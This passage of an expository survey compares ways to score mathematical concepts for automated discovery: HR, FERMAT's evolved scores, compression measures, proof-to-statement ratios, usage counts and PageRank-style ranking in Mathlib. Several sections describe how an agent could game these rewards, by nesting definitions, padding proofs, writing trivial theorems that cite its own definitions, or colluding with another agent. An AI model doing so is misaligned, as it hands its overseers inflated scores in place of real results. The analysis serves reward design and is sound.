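A user can also give HR a target, which makes scoring much easier because HR can measure how close each concept comes to it. One target was to tell apart all the groups with at most six elements, where a group is a set with a multiplication that obeys three axioms. HR found that it could do this by counting the triples of elements a, b and c for which a × b = c and b × c = a. The two groups with four elements, for instance, have 8 and 16 such triples. To set this target, the user had to know the right classification beforehand.

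### FERMAT and the evolution of scores

FERMAT, a program by Tsoukalas and colleagues, uses targets on a larger scale. It stores mathematics as a growing graph that links each definition, conjecture or theorem to the items it was built from. For each definition, it also stores a formal version, a small program that tests the definition on particular numbers, and known examples and counterexamples.

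At each step FERMAT can apply one of nine rules that make definitions or four that make conjectures, or try to prove or disprove a conjecture. In number theory, the automatic prover Z3 attempts the proofs and disproofs, with two seconds for each attempt. One rule repeats an operation, so repeatedly adding 1 gives addition, and repeated addition gives multiplication. A program that starts with only zero, "add 1" and equality can therefore reach the primes in five steps, two to reach multiplication and then the three in the table above.

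FERMAT earns an outside reward of 1 for items on a fixed list. For number theory, the researchers compiled 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mainly from an introductory textbook. A second list has 67 items about the field with 27 elements. Most steps earn no outside reward, so FERMAT also uses each new item's interestingness score as an intrinsic reward, which it computes itself.

At every step, FERMAT uses the score to choose which concepts to build on and which new ones to keep. It scores its existing definitions and draws a few, favouring those with high scores. It then tries some of the rules that apply to them, scores the resulting items, and draws one in the same way.

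Tsoukalas and colleagues included several of HR's scores for comparison, but their own method, EvoAbstract, has a language model write the score as a short Python program. It keeps four separate populations of these programs and runs for 64 rounds. In each round, EvoAbstract gives the model some of the best programs from one population, and the model writes new ones. EvoAbstract tests each new score in 16 runs of FERMAT and records the average number of listed items reached. Every eight rounds, the model also extracts useful pieces of the best programs and stores them in a library of named functions for later programs to use. FunSearch, an earlier method, works similarly but has no such library.

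The table shows how many of the listed items FERMAT reached, on average, in a 60-second run. The arithmetic runs started with zero, one, two, addition, multiplication, divisibility, "less than or equal to" and equality. For the two evolutionary methods, the figures are averages of the best program from each of four attempts.

| How FERMAT chose | Start from zero, "add 1" and equality | Start from arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
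|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's best score, comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 scores that GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Starting from arithmetic, EvoAbstract found nearly three times as many items as HR's best score and more than five times as many as random choice. FunSearch did almost as well, so most of the gain came from evolving the scores, not from the library. The difference of 1.57 between EvoAbstract and FunSearch is meaningless because EvoAbstract's four results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.50 against 2.68 for FunSearch. On the other two starts, EvoAbstract improved faster at first but finished behind. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that the library limited the model to familiar patterns.

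FERMAT reached 23.98 of the 180 items on the list, only about 13%, and the list contains some concepts more than once. FERMAT can define even numbers as those divisible by 2 or as those that are double some number, and the researchers listed such alternatives so that either definition would earn a reward. When it started with the fewest concepts, FERMAT got as far as the number of divisors, one step short of the primes. It did find the primes when it started from arithmetic, but they were only two steps away because it already had multiplication and divisibility.

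The comparison with novelty may also be unfair to HR. Tsoukalas and colleagues give a novelty formula that produces a higher score when more items have the same examples, the reverse of HR's idea. If their program followed this formula, the poor result for novelty is little evidence about HR's version.

### Where the learned scores break down

The outside reward makes the evolved scores good at recovering a particular list. EvoAbstract had more than a thousand trial runs scored against the same list later used to evaluate it, whereas HR's scores were written 25 years before that list existed. An evolved score might reflect something general about useful definitions, or merely which kinds of item appear in an elementary textbook. Either would help the program recover the list, so the reward doesn't show which it is.

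Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved separate scores for each starting theory and did not report trying any score on another theory. One could test whether a score transfers by evolving it on number theory and using it unchanged on the field with 27 elements. Another test would remove everything about primes from the list, evolve a score on the rest, and count how many of the removed items it recovers. Success would still concern known mathematics, but it would show that the score works beyond the list used to evolve it.

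The list also leaves out anything FERMAT's rules can't express, because the researchers chose only items that can be derived from the starting concepts. It therefore can't be used to measure how well a score handles ideas that need a new rule. For example, Grothendieck's move from coverings made of parts of a space to coverings that wrap around it would be hard to describe as the next entry in such a list. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that how a program could create its own production rules is an open problem.

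One advantage of writing scores as programs is that people can read them, though the names in them can mislead. The best program for the smallest start adds up ten quantities. One of them, a "uniqueness" score, counts the examples that are not also counterexamples and divides by the number of examples plus 1. Since nothing can be both an example and a counterexample of the same concept, a concept with n examples always scores n/(n + 1), or 0.9 for nine examples. The score therefore depends only on the number of examples and doesn't measure uniqueness.

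The largest weight goes to "influence", which counts both the items used to build a concept and those FERMAT has since built from it. The score is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because building on a concept raises its score and makes FERMAT more likely to build on it again. AM's rules for passing on interest had a similar effect.

A score that GPT-4o wrote without evolution rewarded items that took many steps to build and had many links to others. FERMAT could increase both counts by building more, so it produced increasingly convoluted items and drifted away from the list. Even the best evolved scores overrated equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

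Many later concepts on the list depend on primes, but by the time FERMAT found the primes, its graph was so large that it rarely chose a useful next step. Even a correct score for the primes might not give them enough of an advantage over everything else in the graph.

These weaknesses follow from scoring a concept mainly by its form and its place in the program's own graph. One alternative is to measure compression by checking whether a definition shortens proofs. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, instead fits scores to the results that mathematicians single out.

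### Rewarding conjectures at the edge of provability

Self-play provers avoid both the fixed list and the hand-written score. In systems such as Minimo and STP, a model proposes statements and tries to prove them, and it gets a reward for proposing statements it can barely prove. A prover learns little from statements it always or never proves, so a statement it proves once or twice in eight attempts is about right. As the prover improves, the proposed statements have to get harder.

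This keeps a prover supplied with suitable problems, but it does not reward new definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that Minimo is limited to the definitions it starts with. Difficulty is also a poor measure of how interesting a statement is, since an arbitrary equation between two long products may be barely provable.

A good definition could even reduce such a reward. Without the colouring, the theorem that dominoes can't cover a mutilated board might be barely provable for some small board and earn the full reward. Once the prover has the colouring, the theorem becomes easy and earns nothing. The colouring would also let the prover handle larger boards, so the model could propose harder statements about them. But any reward would go to those statements, and the colouring would get credit only if it were part of the same attempt.

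## Rewarding definitions for shortening proofs

Proof length distinguishes the useful chessboard colouring from the useless one, which HR's scores can't do. With the squares coloured as on a real board, the proof takes a few lines, while the colouring by multiples of 5 doesn't shorten any proof. Several researchers therefore propose scoring concepts by compression, meaning how much shorter statements and proofs become when people name parts of them and reuse the names. A program can compute such a score once it has some proofs to shorten.

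### What a name saves

Place notation, the system of ones, tens and hundreds, shows how much a few names can shorten what we write. Writing 999 takes 999 symbols if we only have a symbol for one. If we also have symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes 27: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones.

This count leaves out the definitions of ten and a hundred, which also take up space. Gromov and Evdokimov (2026), in *Direct cognition problem*, include them. They study proofs in a small system of logic and write each proof as a string of symbols, where a symbol names an axiom, applies a rule or refers to a stored fragment. Naming a fragment of b symbols that occurs r times saves

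(r − 1)(b − 1) − 2

symbols. Without the name, the r copies take rb symbols. With it, each copy shrinks to one symbol, and the definition takes b + 1, for the fragment itself and a header. The difference is rb − r − (b + 1), which equals the formula.

For example, five copies of a ten-symbol fragment take 50 symbols. Naming the fragment replaces them with five one-symbol references and an 11-symbol definition, which saves 34 symbols. If the fragment occurs only once, naming it turns 10 symbols into 12. Occurrences inside other definitions count too, so a name for the number ten also gets credit for shortening the definition of a hundred.

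### How far a few names can reach

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression Is All You Need* that compressibility distinguishes human mathematics from the mass of all valid deductions. They compare two toy languages. In one, the free abelian monoid, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so an expression records only how many there are of each, as in a tally. In the other, the free monoid, order matters, as it does in a word. For each language, they ask for the largest r such that every expression of up to r basic symbols can be written in at most s symbols once the defined names are available.

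When order doesn't matter, a few names let short expressions cover a large range of numbers. With names for the powers of ten, 27 symbols are enough to write any number up to 999, and 36 are enough for any number up to 9,999. Each additional name extends the range tenfold and requires at most nine more symbols.

Naming more numbers can shorten expressions further. Lagrange proved that every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so if every square has a name, any number can be written with at most four symbols. For example, 999 = 31² + 6² + 1² + 1². But covering the numbers up to a million this way takes 999 new names, while the powers of ten need only six. Aksenov and colleagues think mathematics is more like naming the powers of ten, because people can remember only so many definitions.

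When order matters, naming a few fragments shortens expressions much less. Suppose a language has two letters and 100 named fragments, which makes 102 symbols. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 letters but fewer expressions of up to 149 symbols, so some string needs at least 150 symbols, whichever fragments are named. By the same argument, some string of 2,000 letters needs at least 300. Aksenov and colleagues prove that the reach stays proportional to s even if the number of named fragments of each length grows as fast as any fixed power of that length.

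### Measuring Mathlib

To find out which language mathematics resembles, Aksenov and colleagues measured about 464,000 items in an October 2025 version of Mathlib. They used three quantities:

- Wrapped length is the number of tokens in an item as its author wrote it, with all the names in place.
- Unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after replacing every reference with what it stands for, again and again, until no names remain.
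- Depth is the longest chain of references from the item down to the basic symbols.

A hundred, defined as ten tens, has a wrapped length of 10, an unwrapped length of 100 and a depth of 2. A thousand, defined as ten hundreds, has the same wrapped length, an unwrapped length of 1,000 and a depth of 3.

Mathlib shows a similar pattern. Its depth reaches about 300, and the median wrapped length stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens at almost every depth, while the median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest item when unwrapped, a theorem about Grothendieck's schemes, would take about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols to write out. This is good evidence that mathematicians keep each item short by building on earlier ones, and that the savings in length multiply from layer to layer.

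Mathlib matches place notation only imperfectly. Every power of ten has a wrapped length of 10, so wrapped length can't predict unwrapped length there, whereas in Mathlib the median unwrapped length grows by about a third with each extra token of wrapped length. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes names like the powers of ten with ordinary expressions built from them.

The measurements are also weaker evidence against the second language than they appear. Suppose order matters, and someone names aa, then aaaa, then a string of eight a's, writing each as two copies of the one before. Every name has a wrapped length of 2, and the unwrapped length doubles with each layer, much as in Mathlib. Aksenov and colleagues rule out the second language because names in it would rarely contain one another. That is true of typical names, but someone can choose names that nest, as in this example.

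They also did not measure a library of dull theorems for comparison. Their argument that most valid mathematics is hard to compress is theoretical. Proving that a typical unsatisfiable logical formula has no solution is thought to require checking an exponential number of cases, and no definition would help. The chessboard formula is an exception, which is why it makes a good puzzle.

### Rewarding an item for what it compresses

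Aksenov and colleagues turn these lengths into two scores that an AI agent could use to choose what to explore. Both scores split each theorem or definition into a signature and a body. A theorem's signature is its statement, and its body is the proof. A definition's signature gives the type of thing it defines, and its body is the defining expression.

The first score, T₀, is the unwrapped length of the whole item divided by its wrapped length. It measures how much the existing definitions shorten the item. The second, I₀, is the wrapped length of the body divided by the wrapped length of the signature. A high I₀ means that a short statement needs a long proof, even with all the names available. Aksenov and colleagues expect landmark results such as Fermat's Last Theorem to score exceptionally well.

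T₀ credits the wrong item if the aim is to reward good definitions, because it rewards an item for using definitions but doesn't reward the definitions it uses. In place notation, ten has a T₀ of 10/10 = 1, a hundred has 100/10 = 10, and a thousand has 1,000/10 = 100. Ten gets the lowest score even though the other two depend on it. This is less of a problem for Aksenov and colleagues, who intend to average T₀ over a region of mathematics to see whether definitions help there.

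Trivial items can also easily have a high T₀. One abbreviation in Mathlib's section on vector bundles has 7 tokens and an unwrapped length of about 10⁴⁸, so its T₀ is above 10⁴⁷. A statement that zero is infinitesimal, a special case of something more complicated, has 8 tokens and an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10³¹. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that such items contribute little compression of their own.

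An agent could do this even without Mathlib. It could define a pair of zeros, then a pair of those pairs, and so on for 100 layers. The last definition would contain two references and expand to 2¹⁰⁰ zeros, giving a T₀ of about 6 × 10²⁹.

### The proof-to-statement ratio

I₀ is one version of a simpler idea, that an interesting theorem has a short statement and a long proof. Gangloff attributes the use of the ratio of proof length to statement length to Patel and colleagues' *Learning to Discover Interesting Mathematics* (2026), and tested it on the theorems that mathematicians single out in Mathlib. These are theorems that are listed as main results in the documentation of their files, appear on curated lists such as a well-known list of 100 theorems, or have names. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a theorem singled out in one of these ways above another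 theorem from the same subfield. Chance would give 0.5.

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-to-statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features of the theorem and its proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |

The ratio is clearly better than chance. In two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, as in Mathlib, the results that people put on lists tend to have proofs that are long relative to their statements and to depend on long chains of earlier results. But depth alone does better than the ratio in all three columns, and a weighted combination of features does better still.

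The ratio also has obvious exceptions. Gangloff points out that a routine calculation can have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

Aksenov and colleagues describe a more extreme exception, for which they thank Sam Buss. For any number k, there is a theorem stating that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The statement can be very short even when k is enormous, because a few symbols can describe an enormous number. Pavel Pudlák showed that, in a sufficiently rich and consistent system, any proof of this theorem needs at least about √k symbols. No choice of definitions can shorten the proof below that bound. When k is a trillion, the proof needs a million symbols, up to a constant factor. Larger values of k raise I₀ without limit, and each gives another theorem that hardly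 anyone would want to read.

Aksenov and colleagues propose reducing this problem with a score like Google's PageRank that also counts how much other valuable items depend on a theorem. This would rank such curiosities lower, but I₀ would still have two faults as a reward.

One problem is that an agent could raise I₀ by writing worse proofs. Aryal found that AI-written proofs already use only 31% of the compression available to them, compared with 73% in Mathlib. An agent rewarded for I₀ would have a reason to leave repetition in its proofs.

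The other fault is that a good concept can lower the score of the theorem it helps prove. The right new variables cut the proof for the 20 by 20 chessboard from more than 65 million lines to under a million. The statement stayed the same, so the ratio fell by a factor of more than 65. An agent rewarded for a high ratio would therefore score better on this theorem if it didn't find the colouring.

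### Does compression favour lemmas over concepts?

I₀ is zero for some of the most important definitions. In Lean, a structure declaration defines a kind of object by listing its parts. The declaration of a group, for example, lists a set, a multiplication and the axioms that the multiplication obeys. Such a declaration has no body, so its I₀ is zero no matter what people later do with groups. A definition with a body, such as that of a white square, gets a positive score, but its body is just the defining phrase, so the author can raise the score by making the phrase longer.

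Aksenov and colleagues also tested definitions more directly. Their main analysis counts everything above the basic symbols as a named item, including theorems and lemmas. When they kept only definition-like items as names, they found little compression. This is only weak evidence that definitions compress little, because they report the result in one sentence without a figure, and the filter they give as an example is narrow. It keeps items that define a type or a property, such as "n is prime", but drops functions such as "the number of divisors of n".

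There is a general reason to expect the same result, though. Removing a definition from a library while keeping all the lemmas means replacing each use of the definition with a phrase, whereas removing a lemma means replacing each use with a whole proof, which is usually much longer.

Suppose the phrase for "white" has 7 symbols and occurs 20 times in a proof about the chessboard. By the formula above, naming it saves 19 × 6 − 2 = 112 symbols. Suppose also that the lemma "every domino covers one white square" has a proof of 50 symbols, and that the argument uses it 31 times, once for each domino. Naming the lemma saves 30 × 49 − 2 = 1,468 symbols. The lemma gets about 13 times as much credit as the colouring, although nobody would have thought of the lemma without the colouring.

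Programs that use compression mostly look for lemmas. The fragments that Gromov and Evdokimov name are proofs of lemmas. In *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures*, Wernhard (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a formula is a valuable lemma if its proof compresses a large set of other proofs. Library-learning programs such as *DreamProver* (2026) also collect lemmas for later problems.

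Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban built an earlier program that used compression to invent definitions that shorten existing proofs. Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, report their observation that mathematicians rarely find such mechanically produced definitions interesting and that readers have to work to learn them. This is direct evidence that saving symbols is not enough to make a definition interesting.

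The effort of learning a definition might explain part of the problem. The formula adds only a couple of symbols for each new definition, which may be about right for a computer but is far too low for a person. If learning a name takes as much effort as reading 50 symbols, the fragment in the first example goes from a net saving of 34 symbols to a net loss of 16. A larger penalty would remove many marginal definitions, but it would not separate an interesting definition from a dull one that saves just as much.

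### When repeats don't look alike

Some concepts compress a lot of mathematics, but the compression is hard to measure afterwards. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of filters, which unify many theorems about limits. A function can approach a limit as x tends to a point, to a point from one side, or to infinity, and the limit can be a number or infinity.

Suppose there are five such kinds of limiting behaviour. A theorem about applying one function after another would need a separate version for each combination of kinds for the input, the intermediate value and the output, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 versions. With filters, one theorem covers them all.

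A compression score would rate filters highly if it could compare the one theorem with the 125. But a library that has used filters from the start contains only the one, so there is no repetition to find. Scoring filters would then require reconstructing how mathematicians would have written the library without them, which means guessing which of the versions they would have bothered to prove. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that useful names might be easier to identify in a richer record of mathematics that stored families of related theorems as instances of one pattern.

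A program that searches for identical fragments can miss what the cases have in common, even when all of them are there. In the main run of Gromov and Evdokimov's program, no step of any proof cites the statement "A implies A", so a count of citations would have given it no credit. But 39 steps use a premise that is a special case of it, with some longer formula in place of A. The program counted these uses as well as citations when choosing which statements to keep, and "A implies A" came fifth out of the ten it chose.

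This kind of matching is simple in a small logic, where a program can check whether substituting formulas for letters turns one statement into another. Recognising that a one-sided limit and a limit at infinity are cases of the same concept is much harder, because someone must first define that concept. Much of the value of a good definition comes from making such comparisons possible.

### Compressing everything provable

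All these scores depend on the proofs already in a library. In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Whitammer (2024) suggest more ambitiously that a good library should compress the set of all provable statements, including those not yet proved. (Other papers give the second author's name as Malkin.) The library should be small, measured in bits, yet many provable statements should be within some fixed number of steps, k, of its theorems. A new theorem is useful if adding it brings many more statements within k steps.

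In place notation, numbers correspond to statements and symbols to steps. A library containing only one, ten and a hundred puts every number up to 999 within 27 steps.

Two obvious ways of cheating don't work. An agent could join 50 theorems with "and" and present them as one, but the combined theorem takes about as many bits as the 50 separate ones. It could also add an ugly variant of a theorem already in the library, but this makes the library larger without bringing other statements much closer.

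The proposal suits theory-building better than the other scores do, because it rewards progress towards results that haven't been proved yet. In 1960, étale cohomology had not shortened the proof of any of the Weil conjectures, but the conjectures were provable and the theory was bringing their proofs closer. A perfect judge could therefore have rewarded Grothendieck for the theory before Deligne's proof.

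Bengio and Whitammer mainly discuss theorems, but they expect an agent with this aim to also invent definitions, since names shorten later statements and proofs. They write that a new symbol is useful if it occurs more than once. The formula above gives a slightly stricter condition, because naming a three-symbol fragment that occurs twice saves nothing.

They don't report an experiment, and they acknowledge that the objective takes too much computation to evaluate directly. Barkeshli and colleagues use what they call the silliest example to show how quickly the number of provable statements grows. Repeatedly joining ten true propositions in pairs with "and" gives about 100 new ones after one round, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

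A second difficulty is that almost none of these statements are worth knowing. If every provable statement counts equally, a library gets most of its credit for making worthless statements easier to prove. To avoid that, someone has to decide which statements matter more, which is close to the question the score was supposed to answer.

Bengio and Whitammer suggest a more practical substitute: train a model on a library and test how well it predicts whether other statements are provable, before it tries to prove them. Part of Mathlib could serve as the test set. This would take much less computation, but the test statements would come from human mathematicians, whose choices would decide what counted as useful. Bengio and Whitammer had hoped for an objective that didn't need people to label what is interesting.

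They also suggest that useful theorems tend to be surprising. If a model gives a statement a 1% chance of being true and it turns out to be true, the surprise is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the model gave it 99%, the surprise is only about 0.01 bits. But surprise alone is a poor guide to usefulness. A model can hardly predict whether the trillionth decimal digit of π is odd without calculating it, so the answer carries about one bit of surprise. The same is true of the digits that follow, but none of these answers helps to prove anything else.

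Barkeshli and colleagues list compression among their criteria for an agent that makes discoveries by itself. The agent could rank its new theorems by how much they compress the network of known proofs. A separate criterion is that something independent, such as human evaluation, should confirm the agent's choices. This precaution is sensible because an agent could easily raise T₀ or I₀.

### Searching for the definitions

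A compression score measures the value of a proposed definition. Finding the best set of definitions is a much larger task, because the value of each depends on the others. For example, once a library has a name for ten tens, a name for twenty fives saves less. A program choosing 10 names from 1,000 candidates has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible choices.

Gromov and Evdokimov's program therefore names one fragment at a time. It picks the fragment that saves the most symbols, recalculates the savings for the rest, and stops when naming another wouldn't save any symbols. The total length never increases, but the method doesn't guarantee the shortest result.

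Wernhard simplifies the problem by counting only identical pieces of proof as repeats. There is then a single best way to share them, which a program can compute efficiently. However, the program misses repeats that differ in form.

Aksenov and colleagues leave open whether an agent could search for definitions quickly enough to guide its exploration. T₀ and I₀ take the existing definitions as given, but an agent entering a new subject would have to invent definitions and measure their savings at the same time.

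### Shorter proofs and findable proofs

A definition can also shorten a known proof without making an unknown proof easier to find. A program has to find a proof before it can compress it, so the compression doesn't help with that search.

*Twitch* (2026) tries to connect the two for equations. It takes the proof of a related, easier theorem and looks for the abbreviations that shorten it most. For instance, if f(x, x) occurs often, it might define g(x) as f(x, x). It then biases a theorem prover toward steps that involve the same patterns when proving the harder theorem. This assumes that patterns common in one proof will be common in the other.

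A simpler method is to give the prover the abbreviation as an extra axiom, which *Twitch* describes as a known technique that often works well. But the extra axiom also allows new deductions, which make the search larger, so an abbreviation can shorten the final proof and still make it harder to find.

Gromov and Evdokimov measured the two effects separately for libraries of lemmas. In one test, their program derived 17,202 statements from three axioms and kept ten. These ten lemmas shortened all 30 proofs in a set the program had not seen, from 412 steps in total to 322. Proving the lemmas takes 27 steps, so the net saving is 63 steps.

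In another test, they compared how well different libraries supported further search. The targets were 963 theorems from Metamath. At the start, a library with about 1,280 statements covered 44 of them, and one with 675 statements covered 29. The researchers then ran the same search program for 60 seconds with each library and counted only targets that none of the libraries had covered at the start. On average, the larger library led to 1.56 new targets and the smaller one to 1.59.

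The larger library was therefore much better at covering known results but no better at reaching new ones. The numbers of new targets are tiny, and the test concerned lemmas in elementary logic, so it doesn't settle the matter for definitions in general. But it is a clear case where a library's coverage of known results did not predict what a prover could find with it.

A score based on shortening known proofs gives the researchers' new variables credit only on smaller chessboards, where a solver can manage without them. On the 20 by 20 board, the variables shorten a proof that a solver had already found. On a 100 by 100 board, a proof without such variables would be far too long for any solver to produce, so there would be no proof to shorten.

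## Rewarding definitions for their later use

A score based on usage measures how often later definitions, statements and proofs refer to an item, so it doesn't need a longer proof for comparison. If a program proves the theorem for the 100 by 100 chessboard with the researchers' new variables, each reference to those variables in the proof raises their score. Such a score could have rewarded schemes well before they helped with the Weil conjectures, because geometers were already using the definition by 1962. But a new definition has no uses yet, so its reward has to wait or rely on a forecast of later use.

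### What a usage count rewards

Lean records every item that a statement or proof relies on, so a program can count uses in Mathlib exactly. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) analyses a February 2026 version with 308,129 named items and about 8.4 million links between them. On average, 58 other items refer to a definition, but the median is only 4. For theorems the average is 5.5 and the median is 1, and nearly 45% of theorems are not used by any other item.

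The items with the most users are mostly parts of Lean's machinery. The device that lets Lean read numerals such as 2 has 89,936 users, and the fact that everything equals itself has 69,580. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result in number theory, isn't in the top 100. Li and colleagues conclude that such rankings measure technical utility rather than mathematical depth.

A reward proportional to usage would therefore go mainly to infrastructure. The most used definition, a tool for rewriting statements, has 62,942 users, about as many as 15,000 definitions with the median number of users combined. The chessboard proof has the same problem. It mentions squares, dominoes and equality at least as often as white squares, although the colouring was the only new idea. A count records only how many proofs mention an item and is a poor measure of how much harder those proofs would be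 without it, so it gives little support to the argument that infrastructure deserves the credit because nothing works without it.

Part of this is easy to correct by excluding the 74% of links that Lean inserts automatically. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest are closer to what authors meant to cite. The mathematical concepts with the most users also make a sensible list, with categories at 44,487, the real numbers at 26,637 and topological spaces at 25,310. Once Lean's machinery is excluded, usage looks like a reasonable guide to which definitions matter, at least at the very top of the list.

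A plain count also mixes use in proofs with use in statements. About 44% of the links come only from proofs, 8% only from statements, and the rest from both. A scorer could count the two uses separately and give more weight to statements, because a definition that appears in later statements has given people something new to ask about, not just a tool for proofs. A reward for proving a fixed list of statements misses this contribution.

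The number of times a result is used matches only loosely how important its author considered it. Lean lets an author label a result as a theorem or a lemma, and the choice makes no difference to the checker. Li and colleagues found that theorems have 5.16 users on average and lemmas 3.52, but more than a third of the theorems have none. One lemma, which says that two functions with the same values are equal, has 15,574 users. A famous theorem often ends a line of work, so nothing else in Mathlib cites it. A count within Mathlib also leaves out uses in other projects, such as the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

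Counting total users also favors older definitions. Suppose one definition has gained 5 users a month for 60 months and another has gained 20 a month for 3 months. The older one has 300 users and the newer one 60, even though the newer one is gaining users four times as fast. Counting new users per month only partly corrects for this. Li and colleagues describe how foundational items gain ever more dependents because new work builds on what already exists. A better definition introduced later has to compete with one that hundreds of files already import.

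Counts can still help a prover. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) estimated how useful each unnamed intermediate step in two large formal libraries would be for proving further theorems. They then made the best of these steps, up to millions of them, available to an automatic prover, which proved significantly more new statements as a result. These steps were lemmas, which a prover can apply immediately, whereas a definition usually becomes useful only once there are theorems about it.

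### Passing credit back through the links

A plain count gives a definition the same credit for a use in a landmark theorem as for a use in a throwaway example. Aksenov and colleagues propose a score that tells them apart, modelled on PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who moves from item to item. With probability α the walker follows one of the references in the current item, and otherwise jumps to an item chosen at random. The jumps favour items with a high J₀, a weighted average of the compression scores T₀ and I₀. The probability of moving from item u to item v is

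P(v, u) = α · w(u, v)/W(u) + (1 − α) · J₀(v)/Z,

where w(u, v) is the number of times u refers to v, W(u) is the total number of references in u, and Z is the sum of J₀ over all items. The new score, I₁, is the share of time that the walker spends at each item in the long run.

In the chessboard example, the definition of a white square refers to nothing else. The lemma that every domino covers one white square refers only to the definition. The theorem that dominoes can't cover the board refers to the lemma three times and to the definition once. This example sets J₀ to 1 for the definition, 2 for the lemma and 7 for the theorem, so a jump lands on them with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The fraction w/W is undefined for an item that refers to nothing, so in this example the walker always jumps from the definition.

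When α is 0.8, a walker at the theorem follows a reference to the lemma with probability 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. In the long run, the walker is at the theorem 34.0% of the time, and 48.6% of all moves are jumps. The lemma's score is therefore 0.6 × 0.340 + 0.2 × 0.486, or about 0.302. The table gives all three scores for different values of α.

| Item | J₀ | Score with α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
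| Definition of white | 1 | 0.100 | 0.265 | 0.358 |
| Lemma about dominoes | 2 | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.302 |
| Theorem about the board | 7 | 0.700 | 0.443 | 0.340 |

With α at 0.8, the definition ranks first, although it has the lowest J₀ by far. A reward for definitions should rank it this way, but neither T₀ nor I₀ does. With α at 0.5, however, the definition ranks last. Aksenov and colleagues warn that α needs tuning, because a bad choice puts nearly all the weight on the axioms or on the items with the highest J₀. They don't explain how to tell when α is right, and they propose the score without testing it on Mathlib.

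Li and colleagues computed an ordinary PageRank for Mathlib. The item that builds a category ranked first because a region of about 60,000 items depends on it, even though it isn't among the 20 items used by the most others. This is a real improvement on counting users, but the top ten still included the fact that everything equals itself and an instruction relevant only to Lean.

They also ranked items by betweenness, which measures how often an item lies on the shortest chain of references between two others. This picked out the real numbers, the steps that construct them from fractions, and π, all of which link algebra to analysis. No item was in the top ten by all three measures, so a developer who rewards usage has to decide whether to favour common vocabulary, foundations or links between fields.

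### How an agent could create its own users

Many theorems and definitions can refer to a definition that nobody finds useful. Mathlib has a command that copies theorems about multiplication into theorems about addition, and Li and colleagues found that in some groups of these copies, 80% to 92% are never used by another item. Each copy still refers to other items and so raises their usage counts. This inflation is unintentional, but an agent rewarded for usage would have a reason to inflate the counts deliberately, and could write a thousand trivial theorems about its own definition in a few minutes.

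The PageRank-style score makes this harder, because a use by a worthless item should carry little weight. But the score depends on J₀ to identify worthless items, and an agent can easily raise T₀ by adding nested definitions. Suppose an agent adds to the example above the useless colouring by multiples of 5, with a J₀ of 1, and one trivial theorem about it, padded until its J₀ is 9. With α at 0.8, the useless colouring scores 0.217, higher than the real one at 0.195.

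One defence is to let the walker jump only to statements chosen by someone else, such as a list of open problems. The walker then never visits the trivial theorem, so the useless colouring scores 0. The agent could still mention its definition needlessly in the proof of a listed problem, so a program would have to remove unnecessary steps before counting. A fixed list also brings back a weakness of the proof reward, since a concept that mainly raises new questions would receive no reward.

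Another defence is to count only uses by others. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes an online platform where people and AI agents formalise mathematics together. Contributors earn credit for proving an open statement or for proposing a statement that other proofs later import. Agents are instructed to search for an existing theorem before they add a new one, which should reduce duplicates. The credit is more meaningful when the importer gains nothing from the import. Two agents could defeat the rule by importing each other's statements, as could one agent with two accounts.

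### Gangloff's test on theorems

None of this shows whether usage tracks what mathematicians value. Gangloff tested usage against mathematicians' choices and asked whether those choices can be predicted from ex-ante features, which a program can compute as soon as an item is written.

The main label, described earlier, is whether a Mathlib file's documentation lists a theorem among its main results. Of 237,115 theorems written by hand, 3,205 are listed.

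The ex-ante features of a theorem include:

- the length of its statement and the number of hypotheses of each kind;
- how surprising a language model finds the statement, and how much it differs from earlier ones;
- the size of the proof, alone and relative to the statement;
- the length of the longest chain of results below the theorem;
- how evenly its references are spread over subfields (a theorem that draws equally on four subfields scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits).

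The usage features are the number of users, an ordinary PageRank, the number of subfields the users come from, and how much shorter the library is because the theorem is stated once instead of being proved again everywhere it is used.

Gangloff replaced each measurement with its percentile within the subfield, so that an area with long proofs gets no advantage. Gangloff then used logistic regression to give each feature a weight, fitting the weights on some files and testing them on others. A theorem's score is the weighted sum of its features. The ex-ante features together reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.581 for usage alone. Adding usage to the ex-ante features changed the AUROC by 0.000, and by at most 0.003 for curated lists and named theorems.

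The model gives higher scores to theorems with long proofs, deep chains of earlier results, explicit hypotheses, and proofs that draw on several subfields. Gangloff also trained it on Mathlib's curated lists as they stood at four past dates and used it to rank the theorems that weren't yet on them. It tended to rank the theorems that curators later added above the rest, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.85. An agent that produces theorems could therefore get a useful score for them before anyone uses them.

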